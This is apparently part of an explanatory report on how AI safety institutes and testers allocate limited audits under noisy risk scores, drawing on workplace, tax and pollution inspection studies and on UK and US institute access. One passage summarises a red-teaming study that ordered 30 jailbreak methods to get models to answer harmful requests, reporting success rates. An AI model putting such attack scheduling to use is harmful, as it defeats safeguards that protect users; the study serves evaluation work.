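Concentrating on the first harm reduces the weighted total by about 5%, even though the other two get worse. Without the extra weight on the first harm, the total would have risen from 2.51 to 2.59, so the auditor needs to be confident about which harms matter most. Burnat and Davidson also propose an algorithm that accounts for the developer's response. Their main measure gives more weight to harms that the audit observes poorly. The algorithm reduced this measure by 5% to 14% when all harms mattered equally and by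 20% to 44% when they did not. All the data were synthetic, and the measure is not an estimate of undetected harm.

### Why targeted audits leave misses uncorrected

An institute that audits only high scorers can discover that a harmless system scored too high and adjust the screen, but it will miss dangerous systems that scored too low because it never audits them. Over several rounds, it will correct many scores downwards and almost none upwards.

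The audit record can also make the screen look better than it is. Suppose the screen always scores systems in one language 30 points too low, so none of them gets an audit. The record will contain no evidence of the problem, so the institute could check the screen against hundreds of past audits without finding it.

Infrequent checks cause a similar problem when risk changes over time. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) considers a monitor that can see every input to a model but has a limited budget for checking whether the outputs are wrong. If it checks one output in every 100, a rise in risk just after a check goes undetected for the next 99. The monitor can react sooner by checking more outputs whenever the inputs change, but the change may be harmless, in which case it could end up checking nearly every output unnecessarily. When Cao applied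 a model of incomes in California to two other places with comparable changes in inputs, its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

### What random audits reveal and what they cost

To learn about the dangerous systems its ranking misses, an institute has to audit some systems that the ranking would leave out, as some tax authorities do with tax returns. It should choose them at random, then weight each dangerous system it finds by the inverse of that system's chance of being selected, as Ao and colleagues did with human reviews.

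Suppose an institute oversees 1,000 deployments and can audit 120. It audits the 50 with the highest scores and draws the other 70 at random from two groups.

| Risk score | Deployments | Audits | Chance of audit | Dangerous ones found | Weight of each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 | 50 | 100% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Middle | 150 | 30 | 20% | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Lowest | 800 | 40 | 5% | 1 | 20 | 20 |

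Without the weights, the institute might conclude that 24 in 120 deployments, or 20%, are dangerous. The weighted estimate is 55 in 1,000, or 5.5%. If the institute had audited only the 50 highest scorers, it would have missed an estimated 35 of the 55 dangerous deployments, or 64%.

The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 21 deployments, mostly because one discovery among the lowest scorers counts as 20 deployments. Halving that error would take nearly four times as many random audits. Random audits also find fewer dangerous deployments. Using all 70 audits on the middle group, at its rate of one in ten, would have found about seven instead of four. The weighted estimate assumes that developers cannot refuse an audit.

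Counting misses this way is impractical for a small programme. Suppose the auditor in the 100-system example, with eighty good scores and twenty rough ones, audits the eight systems with the highest corrected scores and two chosen at random from the other 92. The average true risk of the ten audited systems falls from 64.8 to 62.3, about as low as under the raw ranking. Only about 2.5 of those 92 systems have a true risk above 65, so the random audits would find one about every 19 rounds. *The Verification Tax* (2026) describes a similar limit on checking whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. Such a check becomes feasible only when the sample size times the error rate reaches about 1.

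Two random audits would also do little to deter cheating. Each of the 92 systems would have about a 2% chance of being audited, so to deter a developer from submitting a false score, the penalty would have to be more than 46 times what the developer gained from it.

Random audits can reveal a biased group of scores much sooner, because every result helps, whether or not the system is dangerous. In the earlier case, the twenty roughly tested systems have a mean true risk of 60 but the auditor assumes 50, so their corrected scores are 8 points too low on average. If both random audits in each round went to this group, the auditor would have six accurate results after three rounds. The gap between true risk and corrected score has a standard deviation of about 9 points across systems, so the average gap over six audits has a standard error of about 3.7, and the auditor would probably notice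 the bias.

Because the auditor would check the results after every round, an ordinary confidence interval would give too many false alarms. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to stay valid however often the auditor checks.

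## What happened when inspectors chose targets by noisy scores?

Road engineers, workplace inspectors, tax authorities and pollution regulators choose a few targets from long lists, using records that partly reflect luck. Some of their programmes chose targets partly at random, so researchers could measure how well the targeting worked.

### Roads that get safer by themselves

Road authorities often start safety work at the sites that had the most crashes last year. But crashes are rare at any one junction, so a high count is partly bad luck, and the worst sites tend to have fewer crashes the next year even if nobody changes anything. This effect is called regression to the mean. An authority that installs signals at those sites and compares the counts before and after will credit the signals with some of the fall that would have happened anyway.

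Ezra Hauer, an engineer at the University of Toronto, did much to develop the usual correction, a form of empirical Bayes. The *Highway Safety Manual*, which American state highway officials first published in 2010, includes it both for ranking sites and for evaluating improvements. Engineers first predict how many crashes a site of that type, with that much traffic, would normally have. They then average the prediction with the site's own count over the same period:

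expected crashes = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, where w = 1/(1 + k × predicted)

Here k measures how much similar sites really differ. Suppose k is 0.5 and two junctions each had eight crashes last year. One is busy, and junctions like it average six crashes a year, so w is 0.25 and the estimate is 7.5. The other is quiet, and junctions like it average one, so w is 0.67 and the estimate is 3.3. If the authority rebuilt the quiet junction and it then had three crashes in a year, nearly all of the apparent improvement would be luck.

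A longer record needs less correction. If the quiet junction had eight crashes in each of four years, its estimate would rise from 3.3 to 5.7 crashes a year.

The two junctions tie when ranked by raw counts, and the busy one ranks first when the counts are corrected. But the quiet junction has 2.3 more crashes than is normal for its type, compared with 1.5 more for the busy one, so an authority looking for faults it can fix might start with the quiet one. The manual offers both kinds of ranking.

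### Workplace inspections and a lottery

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces and, with its state partners, can visit less than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting programme chose workplaces by their injury rates. OSHA collected records from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. The injury rates were two years old when inspectors used them.

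Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used a lottery within the programme to estimate the effect of inspections. When a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, OSHA's software picked some at random. Luck had raised the past injury rates of the chosen and unchosen workplaces equally, on average, so a later difference between them would show the effect of the inspections. Comparing inspected workplaces with all others would have made inspections look harmful, because inspected workplaces are more dangerous to begin with. A comparison of the same workplaces before and after inspection would have overstated the benefit because of regression to the mean.

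The sample contained 16,141 cases, each a workplace on one year's list. Within four years of the lottery year, OSHA had inspected 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others. Being chosen reduced serious injuries (those that cause days away from work) by about 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. After adjusting for the chosen workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect and the others that it did, Johnson and colleagues estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

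Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, gives more cautious figures from the analysis the researchers planned in advance. Over four years, injuries fell by an estimated 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection and 4%, or 0.8 injuries each, at those OSHA inspected because they were chosen. Neither effect was quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The 4% estimate doesn't account for later inspections of the unchosen workplaces, so it is probably too low. But the gap between 4% and the headline 9% shows how much the headline result depends on adjusting for those inspections.

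### How many more injuries could OSHA have prevented?

Johnson and colleagues also estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved under other rules. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a Conversable Economist blog post about the study, quotes the results.

| Workplaces that OSHA would inspect | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Those with the most injuries in past years | 1.9 times |
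| Those with the most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, by estimate | 2.2 times |

The first rule averages four years of records instead of using a single year, and it achieves three-quarters of the best rule's gain without machine learning. The blog suggests that noise is the reason. A workplace with one bad episode in twenty years can top a one-year list, even though an inspection would do little there. Four bad years are more likely to reflect a real problem.

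Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gain, some of which may come from a better choice of what to measure. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the machine-learning model predicted the total number of injuries. Ranking by totals favours large workplaces, where the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries.

The last two rules correspond to ranking AI systems by risk and by what an audit would achieve. For OSHA, the difference between the two was small (2.1 against 2.2) and well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article by the same researchers, says that better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers from injury over a decade, a social benefit of nearly $1 billion.

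Better targeting could also change how employers behave, which these estimates don't include. Johnson and colleagues tested for this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for the primary list. Those just above were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within about two years. Among workplaces that weren't inspected, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year. The standard error was about 6%, so the test could have missed a modest deterrent effect. Injury rates didn't bunch just below the cutoff, which suggests that employers weren't adjusting their records to avoid a visit. That would have been difficult because the cutoff usually changed from year to year, and OSHA checked a sample of records and fined employers for false ones.

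A ranking by reported injuries can still miss dangerous workplaces. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform complained that the ranking led OSHA to many firms that complied fully with the rules. It also overlooked firms that under-reported injuries or whose hazards had not yet caused serious harm. The current programme partly addresses this. According to the US Department of Labor (2025), OSHA may now select workplaces whose injury rates are high, rising, or suspiciously far below the industry average.

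### Finding unpaid tax while estimating the total

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns to recover unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what all taxpayers owe and what they pay. It uses separate audits for the two purposes. About 15,000 random audits a year support the estimate, and a risk score guides most of the effort to recover money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Their method works as follows:

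1. A model predicts the unpaid tax on each return from 500 pieces of information.
2. The IRS may audit a few returns with the highest predictions automatically.
3. The method groups returns into bands by predicted risk and draws the remaining audits at random, giving higher bands a better chance.
4. To estimate the average for all taxpayers, it weights each audit result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection.

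One setting controls how strongly the draw favours risky returns. A stronger preference finds more unpaid tax but makes the estimate noisier.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on past random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew the unpaid tax on every return. Each year, the program could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and the results arrived a year late. They compared the method with always choosing the returns with the highest predictions, mixing high predictions with random choices, and choosing only at random. For the first two, they used the model's predictions to estimate the population average.

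| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| High predictions with some random choices | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Risk bands, strong preference for risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
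| Risk bands, weaker preference for risk | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The confidence intervals for the first four methods overlap, so their order by revenue is uncertain, but all four found over three times as much revenue as random audits. Henderson and colleagues prefer risk bands because the estimate is unbiased in theory, which is a priority for the IRS.

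That guarantee comes with larger errors overall. The typical total error, calculated as the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation, is about 25% for the better of the two risk-band settings, 19% for the highest predictions and 10% for the mixture. The mixture's estimates were also more accurate than those from purely random audits, because the model reused information from earlier years. But the researchers could measure the mixture's bias only because they knew every answer. An agency that relied on the model would need further random audits to learn how large the bias was.

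Another method gave extra priority to returns whose predictions were uncertain. It audited more people with high incomes but found no more unpaid tax than auditing the returns with the highest predictions. Predictions for high incomes may be uncertain because the model has few examples, it lacks useful information, or even thorough audits miss some evasion by rich taxpayers. Extra audits would help more with the first problem than with the other two. An institute that ranks AI systems for audits by the value of information could face the same difficulty.

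### Inspectors' judgement against random visits

Extra inspections assigned at random did little by themselves in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the industrial plants that received them complied only slightly more often. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for some plants. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

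Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Random visits seldom reached the extremely polluting plants, which bear most of the costs of regulation. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the ordinary group.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected a few far more often than the rest. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model how the regulator and the plants behaved. In simulations with this model, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. But the regulator had poor information about pollution,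 and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

Knowing roughly where the worst offenders are can therefore help a great deal, as in the 100-system example, where the flawed raw ranking did much better than random choice. OSHA's random inspections are consistent with this, because OSHA chose randomly from a list of workplaces with high injury rates.

### When the gains from better targeting are illusions

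Nobody inspected workplaces under the three alternative OSHA rules, and the regulator in Gujarat never replaced all its inspections with random ones, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened. Such estimates can suffer from the winner's curse too. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn that a common way of making them can show large gains where none exist.

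The faulty approach uses a model to choose the best decisions, then uses the model's own predictions to calculate how much better those decisions are. The winner's curse inflates the calculated gain. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers from a leading management journal that estimated the benefits of such decisions. All but two relied on model predictions in this way, and 35 used the same model for both steps.

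Fitting a second model to separate data removes the effect of random noise, but not of errors that both models share. In one of the paper's examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose and then falls to zero near the maximum. Suppose the fall begins at 95% of the maximum dose. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data is accurate over most of the range, but it slopes upward, so its predicted benefit is highest at the maximum dose. The line predicts 97.5% of the best achievable benefit there, but the true benefit is zero. A second sample would produce almost the same line and appear to confirm the false gain.

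Bastani and colleagues then simulated placing refugees in 43 American locations. They designed the simulation so that no way of matching people to places could raise overall employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 others. The models' predictions implied employment gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies of real refugees. These false gains appeared even though the models predicted employment accurately on average.

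The safest check uses outcomes from a period when placements were random, which researchers set aside before designing the rule. They count only the people whose actual placement matched the rule's recommendation, and weight each person by the inverse of the probability of that placement. This method doesn't require predicting how people would have done in other locations. But with 43 locations, few people match, so the estimates are very noisy.

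In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), some of whom had proposed the matching method, applied this check to real American placements, which were close to random. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees found work, and the model predicted that matching would add 13.2 percentage points. The model-free estimate was 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. In newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points, and the model-free estimate was 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

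Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse didn't produce the original gains. They attribute this to the models pulling predictions towards the average, much as shrinkage does, and so understating the differences between locations. The intervals are too wide to settle the question, since they are also compatible with a gain half as large as the model's. Bastani and colleagues claim only that the usual evaluation could not have shown that refugee matching works, not that it fails.

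The OSHA estimates hold up fairly well against this criticism. Johnson and colleagues built their models on half of the lottery sample and used the other half to measure how many injuries inspections prevented in the workplaces each rule would target. They measured this by comparing workplaces the lottery had chosen for inspection with those it hadn't, so the results didn't rely on the model's predictions. They repeated this over 250 random splits. The totals are less certain because they assume that inspections work equally well in similar workplaces outside the lottery. The model predicted injuries about equally well inside and outside the lottery, explaining around 70% of the variation, but nobody could check the predicted effects of inspections in the same way.

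The IRS results don't have this error because they count the tax that real audits found. But the table reports the best settings Henderson and colleagues tried, so small differences between methods may be luck. The winner's curse is very unlikely to explain a threefold advantage over random audits.

The Gujarat comparison depends more on a model. The regulator didn't use that model to choose its targets, so it couldn't exploit the model's errors. But if the model is wrong about how plants respond to inspections, the true advantage of the regulator's judgement could be larger or smaller than threefold.

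### What carries over to AI audits

An AI auditor has far fewer cases to learn from than OSHA, whose lottery covered more than 16,000 cases and could still barely detect the effect of inspections. With 100 AI systems, equally variable results and the same mix of chosen and unchosen cases, the standard error would rise from 1.7 percentage points to about 22. An audit programme would have to cut harm by more than 40% for the result to be statistically significant. The auditor also couldn't train a prediction model like OSHA's on so few systems, though it might be able to train one on thousands of deployments of a single AI model.

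Injury records count the harm that inspectors want to prevent. The rate of harmful answers in a test is only a substitute for harm in use, and AI auditors have no comparable outcome data, collected the same way for every system, to check it against. The tax and workplace studies could show that their predictions were accurate because reliable results eventually arrived. An AI developer may replace a system before enough evidence accumulates, and a two-year-old score may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

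OSHA had to wait four years to collect four years of injury data, but an AI auditor can give a model four independent sets of requests in quick succession. Averaging the results would reduce noise in the same way, though it wouldn't reduce systematic error.

The absence of gaming in OSHA's records is also weak evidence that AI developers would not game their risk scores. Employers could not easily predict the cutoff, whereas a developer may know exactly which test determines its score.

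AI auditors could copy OSHA's lottery with little loss in targeting. Suppose all the systems in the 100-system example get the good test. The auditor could audit the five with the highest scores and draw the other five audits at random from the next ten systems. The average true risk of the audited systems would fall only from 65.7 to 65.0, because systems that close together in the ranking differ little in expected risk. Each lottery would allow a fair comparison between the five systems drawn and the five not drawn. It would take many rounds to show whether audits reduce harm, but institutes that test similar systems could pool their results.

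## How is AI safety testing allocated now, and with what results?

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models, often before release. Both rely on developers to share models voluntarily, so they cannot always test the models they consider riskiest. In September 2026, the British institute lacked access to at least one major new model for reasons unrelated to its own view of the risks. Testers have much more control over how they divide trials within a single system, and two recent experiments compared ways to do this.

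### Budgets and staff

In its October 2025 research plans, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The £60 million a year was meant to maintain AISI's existing operations. techUK, a trade association, lists another £120 million for AISI in *Budget Bytes* (2026), its summary of the autumn 2026 budget. That equals two years of funding at £60 million a year, but techUK doesn't state the period it covers. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025/26, AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

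The American institute, part of NIST, is much smaller. The government recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Members of Congress wrote in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that it received $10 million of the $55 million allocated to NIST's work on AI. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal presented a request in *NIST Budget Update* (2026) to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million, which Congress had not yet approved. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

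CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

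Both institutes may be too small to audit advanced AI. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine American auditing regimes, in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power, for *Public vs Private Bodies*. They give a rough first estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees to do this work. They advise public auditors to concentrate on cases where the risks are severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are costly to verify.

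That advice is mainly about which audits to leave to private firms, and it doesn't cover which system a public institute should examine first. For example, high cost is a reason for a public institute to do an audit itself, but it lowers the audit's rank when the institute compares its own audits by value for money.

### When the UK institute lacked access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

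Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had replied to ITPro by the time ITPro published its article. The Mythos 5.1 case is better documented because de Zoete confirmed it in writing.

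The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* carries a Bloomberg interview in which Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

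Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days before AISI regained access. They point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change this. They suggest AISI should also help build a British industry of private AI auditors and do more research in areas such as verification. These steps would make AISI less dependent on early access but would not make up for a missed test of a new model.

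### What missing models do to a ranking

Losing access to some systems does little harm if the loss is unrelated to their risk. Suppose every system in the 100-system example gets the good test, but the auditor cannot examine twenty systems chosen at random. The average true risk of the ten audited systems falls from 65.7 to 64.7, and the audits cover about 6.1 of the ten riskiest systems instead of 6.8.

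The loss is far greater if the missing systems are the most dangerous. If the auditor cannot examine the ten riskiest, the ten systems it audits instead have an average true risk of about 58. That is about as low as if every system had received only the rough test, even though the scores are good.

The September episode may have been closer to the second case, because the models involved were new and among the most capable. Shrinkage can't correct for the missing models, because they have no scores. An institute could estimate their risk from the developer's own results or from its tests of earlier versions, but the estimate would be uncertain, and the institute couldn't follow up with an audit. Its most useful response may be to publish a list of the models it wanted to test and could not, because people may otherwise assume that a model without a bad report has passed.

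### A five-month test that lasted five hours

Testers who have access to models may still lack tests that can distinguish between them. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which required breaking into the network of a fictional research company. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and AISI said "it was solved the first time we used it".

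A test that the strongest models all solve can't rank them, even if one is much more capable than the others. More trials would not help, because the error comes from the test's upper limit. AISI calls its results a floor and thinks the models' true capabilities are probably higher. But the simulated network had no human defenders, so success there doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

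An institute has to divide its budget between running its existing tests and building harder ones. If a new test takes five months to build and may be out of date on its first use, an institute that spends its whole budget testing current models will soon be unable to rank newer ones. AISI plans to give the same test to other companies' models, where it could still separate those that solve it from those that don't.

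### Companies' own thresholds

Developers also test their own models, and some have published the rules they intend to follow, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

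Under these criteria, a good framework pairs a measure of risk with a measure of safety. If the risk measure passes a stated threshold, the company's safeguards must meet a second threshold, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment. The risk threshold works like a screening cutoff because it determines which models get more attention.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the written commitments in companies' frameworks at the end of 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.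 Because the scores cover written commitments, a company may behave more carefully than its framework requires, and later versions of the frameworks may score differently.

Vague thresholds make it impossible to calculate how often noise changes the outcome. Suppose instead that a company sets a precise threshold, promising a closer examination of any model that completes more than 20% of 50 dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 22% should get one, but 44% of the time it will complete ten tasks or fewer and not get one.

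The company could allow for this with a safety margin. If it lowered the threshold to 15%, the same model would go unexamined only 11% of the time. The lower threshold would also lead to more unnecessary examinations. A model with a true rate of 10% would exceed it about 12% of the time, compared with 1% for the original.

Noise does more harm if the company tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score, because that score will tend to understate the version's true rate (the winner's curse in reverse). Suppose five versions all have a true rate of 22%, and each attempts its own set of 50 tasks. The lowest of the five scores will average about 15%, and at least one version has a 95% chance of scoring at or below the 20% threshold. The company can report that low score unless its framework requires a fresh test or a statistical correction such as shrinkage.

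Most of the twelve companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They concentrate on a few known categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Much like the low-scoring systems that an institute never audits, harms outside those categories go untested, so they get no score.

Laws increasingly rely on companies' safety frameworks. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish one, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company has little reason to adopt a precise threshold if that mainly makes its violations easier to prove.

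### Spending 50 trials on one agent

Once testers have a system, they still have to decide which scenarios to try and how often. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this problem with an AI agent that handled airline customers' requests. They had records of 824 trials covering 70 scenarios, from looking up a flight to cancelling a reservation. The agent never failed in 24 of the scenarios. To compare several rules for choosing trials, the researchers replayed these records 30 times for each rule.

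They first gave each scenario an impact score based on how much a failure would matter. Irreversible actions scored 5, other changes scored 3 or 4, and simply giving information scored 1. Their adaptive rule then worked as follows:

1. Run a scenario chosen at random and record whether the agent fails.
2. Update the estimated failure rates, both for that scenario and for others with similar features.
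3. For every scenario, draw a plausible failure rate at random from the range that fits the results so far.
4. Multiply each rate by the scenario's impact score and run the scenario with the highest product.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the trials run out.

This method is called Thompson sampling. A scenario with few trials has a wide range of plausible failure rates, so the random draw in step 3 will sometimes be high and the scenario will get another trial. As results accumulate, the range narrows and the rule increasingly favours scenarios that have failed often.

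The rule also applies a form of shrinkage by starting every scenario with four imaginary trials. One is a failure, one is a success, and the other two are divided between failure and success according to a failure rate predicted from the scenario's features. If the predicted rate is 30%, the initial estimate is 40%. After one real failure, the estimate rises to 52%, whereas the raw failure rate would be 100%.

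The next table gives the results for a budget of 50 trials. Impact-weighted failures are the sum of the impact scores of the failures found, and the highest possible total under any rule was 250.

| How the tester chooses scenarios | Failures found | Impact-weighted failures | Impact-weighted failures per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns for all | about 22 | 62 | 636 |
| Highest failure rate so far | about 42 | 166 | 1,388 |
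| Highest failure rate × impact | about 42 | 205 | 2,897 |
| Adaptive rule | about 44 | 215 | 3,207 |

The adaptive rule found about twice as many failures as equal turns, and the failures it found were more serious on average. It used only 3% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34% for equal turns. But a simpler rule did nearly as well by usually choosing the scenario with the highest observed failure rate multiplied by impact, and occasionally choosing at random. The adaptive rule's advantage over the simpler rule was larger with 300 trials, when it found 906 impact-weighted failures, compared with 830 for the simpler rule and 372 for equal turns. With 700 trials there was almost nothing left to find, and all the rules that learned from results did about equally well.

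The fivefold advantage per dollar is less certain than the advantage per trial because it counts only the cost of the simulated customers, less than 10 cents for 50 trials, and not the cost of running the agent. If every trial cost the same, the advantage would be about 3.5 to 1.

These results also come from an agent that failed often, in roughly 42% of the trials chosen by equal turns, so the adaptive rule quickly had failures to learn from. If the agent had failed once in a thousand trials, 50 trials would probably have produced no failures, and the rule would have had to rely on its impact scores and initial guesses. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and every scenario involved an airline, so the size of the gain may be very different elsewhere.

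### Five attempts per request

A red team must similarly choose among attack methods. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used 30 published methods for getting models to answer harmful requests, making at most five attempts per request and stopping at the first success. The simplest approach tried the methods in order of their success rates on a separate set of requests. Another had a language model adjust that order to suit the request and the model being tested.

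| Model tested and order of attempts | Success on first attempt | Within three attempts | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, past success rates | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2, past success rates | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, adjusted by a language model | 39% | 74% | 79% |

The adjusted order was two points better for GPT-5.2, a small difference for a test of about 100 requests. It helped more when the researchers added defences to the model, which made past success rates a poorer guide. With one defence, the adjusted order raised success on the first attempt by 19 points. The researchers also found that updating the order after each request was most useful when the old success rates no longer applied. A red team that relies on last year's ranking may use its few attempts on methods that the developer has since blocked.

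The budget affects the results much more than the order does. On the same requests, GPT-5.2's measured success rate rises from 36% with one attempt to 77% with five, and the gap between it and DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrinks from 56 points to 22. An auditor who compares risk scores from two red teams therefore needs to know how many attempts each team made per request.

### Finding failures and estimating risk

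Both experiments reward testers for finding failures, which helps developers fix them, but an auditor can't use the same results to judge how risky a system is. The adaptive rule's trials ended in failure about 87% of the time, twice the rate under equal turns, because the rule directed more trials to the worst scenarios.

Estimates for individual scenarios can instead be too low. Suppose an agent fails a scenario half the time, and a tester runs the scenario once, drops it if the agent succeeds, and runs it once more if the agent fails. Half the time the recorded failure rate is zero, and otherwise it averages 75%, so the overall average is 37.5% instead of 50%. The average is too low because a scenario dropped after a lucky success gets no further trials that could correct its estimate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials should not be treated as safe.

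The inverse weights used for human reviews of a biased screen would work poorly here because the adaptive rule soon gives many scenarios almost no chance of selection. It would be simpler to reserve some trials for randomly chosen scenarios and estimate the overall rate from those alone.

Counting failures can also reward finding the same failure repeatedly. If one scenario fails ten times, each failure adds to the total, although an auditor learns much less from the tenth than from the first. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. An auditor could reduce this problem by giving less credit for repeated failures.

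The rules would also be harder to use for choosing among companies' systems. In the airline experiment, each trial took few resources, and its result was available before the next choice. An institute may run several deep audits at once and wait weeks for the results, so it can update its ranking only a few times a year. The system it wants to audit next may also be unavailable.

### Has anyone measured misdirected AI audits?

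None of these studies measures how often noisy scores have led to real audits of the wrong AI systems. The two experiments divide trials within one agent or one model. The leaderboard study by Xu and colleagues measured errors in published rankings, but nobody was using those rankings to allocate audits. The best measurements of this kind of error still come from workplace inspections and tax audits.

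To measure the problem for AI, an institute would have to record every system's preliminary score, the uncertainty in that score, which systems it chose to audit, and the audit results. It would also have to audit some systems that its ranking left out. Outsiders can't reconstruct this information in the US. CAISI has stopped publishing, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

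The study would not have to be very large. In the original 100-system example, with its mix of good and rough tests, ranking by raw scores and ranking by corrected scores agree on between five and six of the ten systems to audit. Auditing those systems would not show which ranking is better, so an institute would need to compare only the four or five systems that the raw ranking alone selects with the four or five that the corrected ranking alone selects. The average true risks of these two groups differ by about 6 points.

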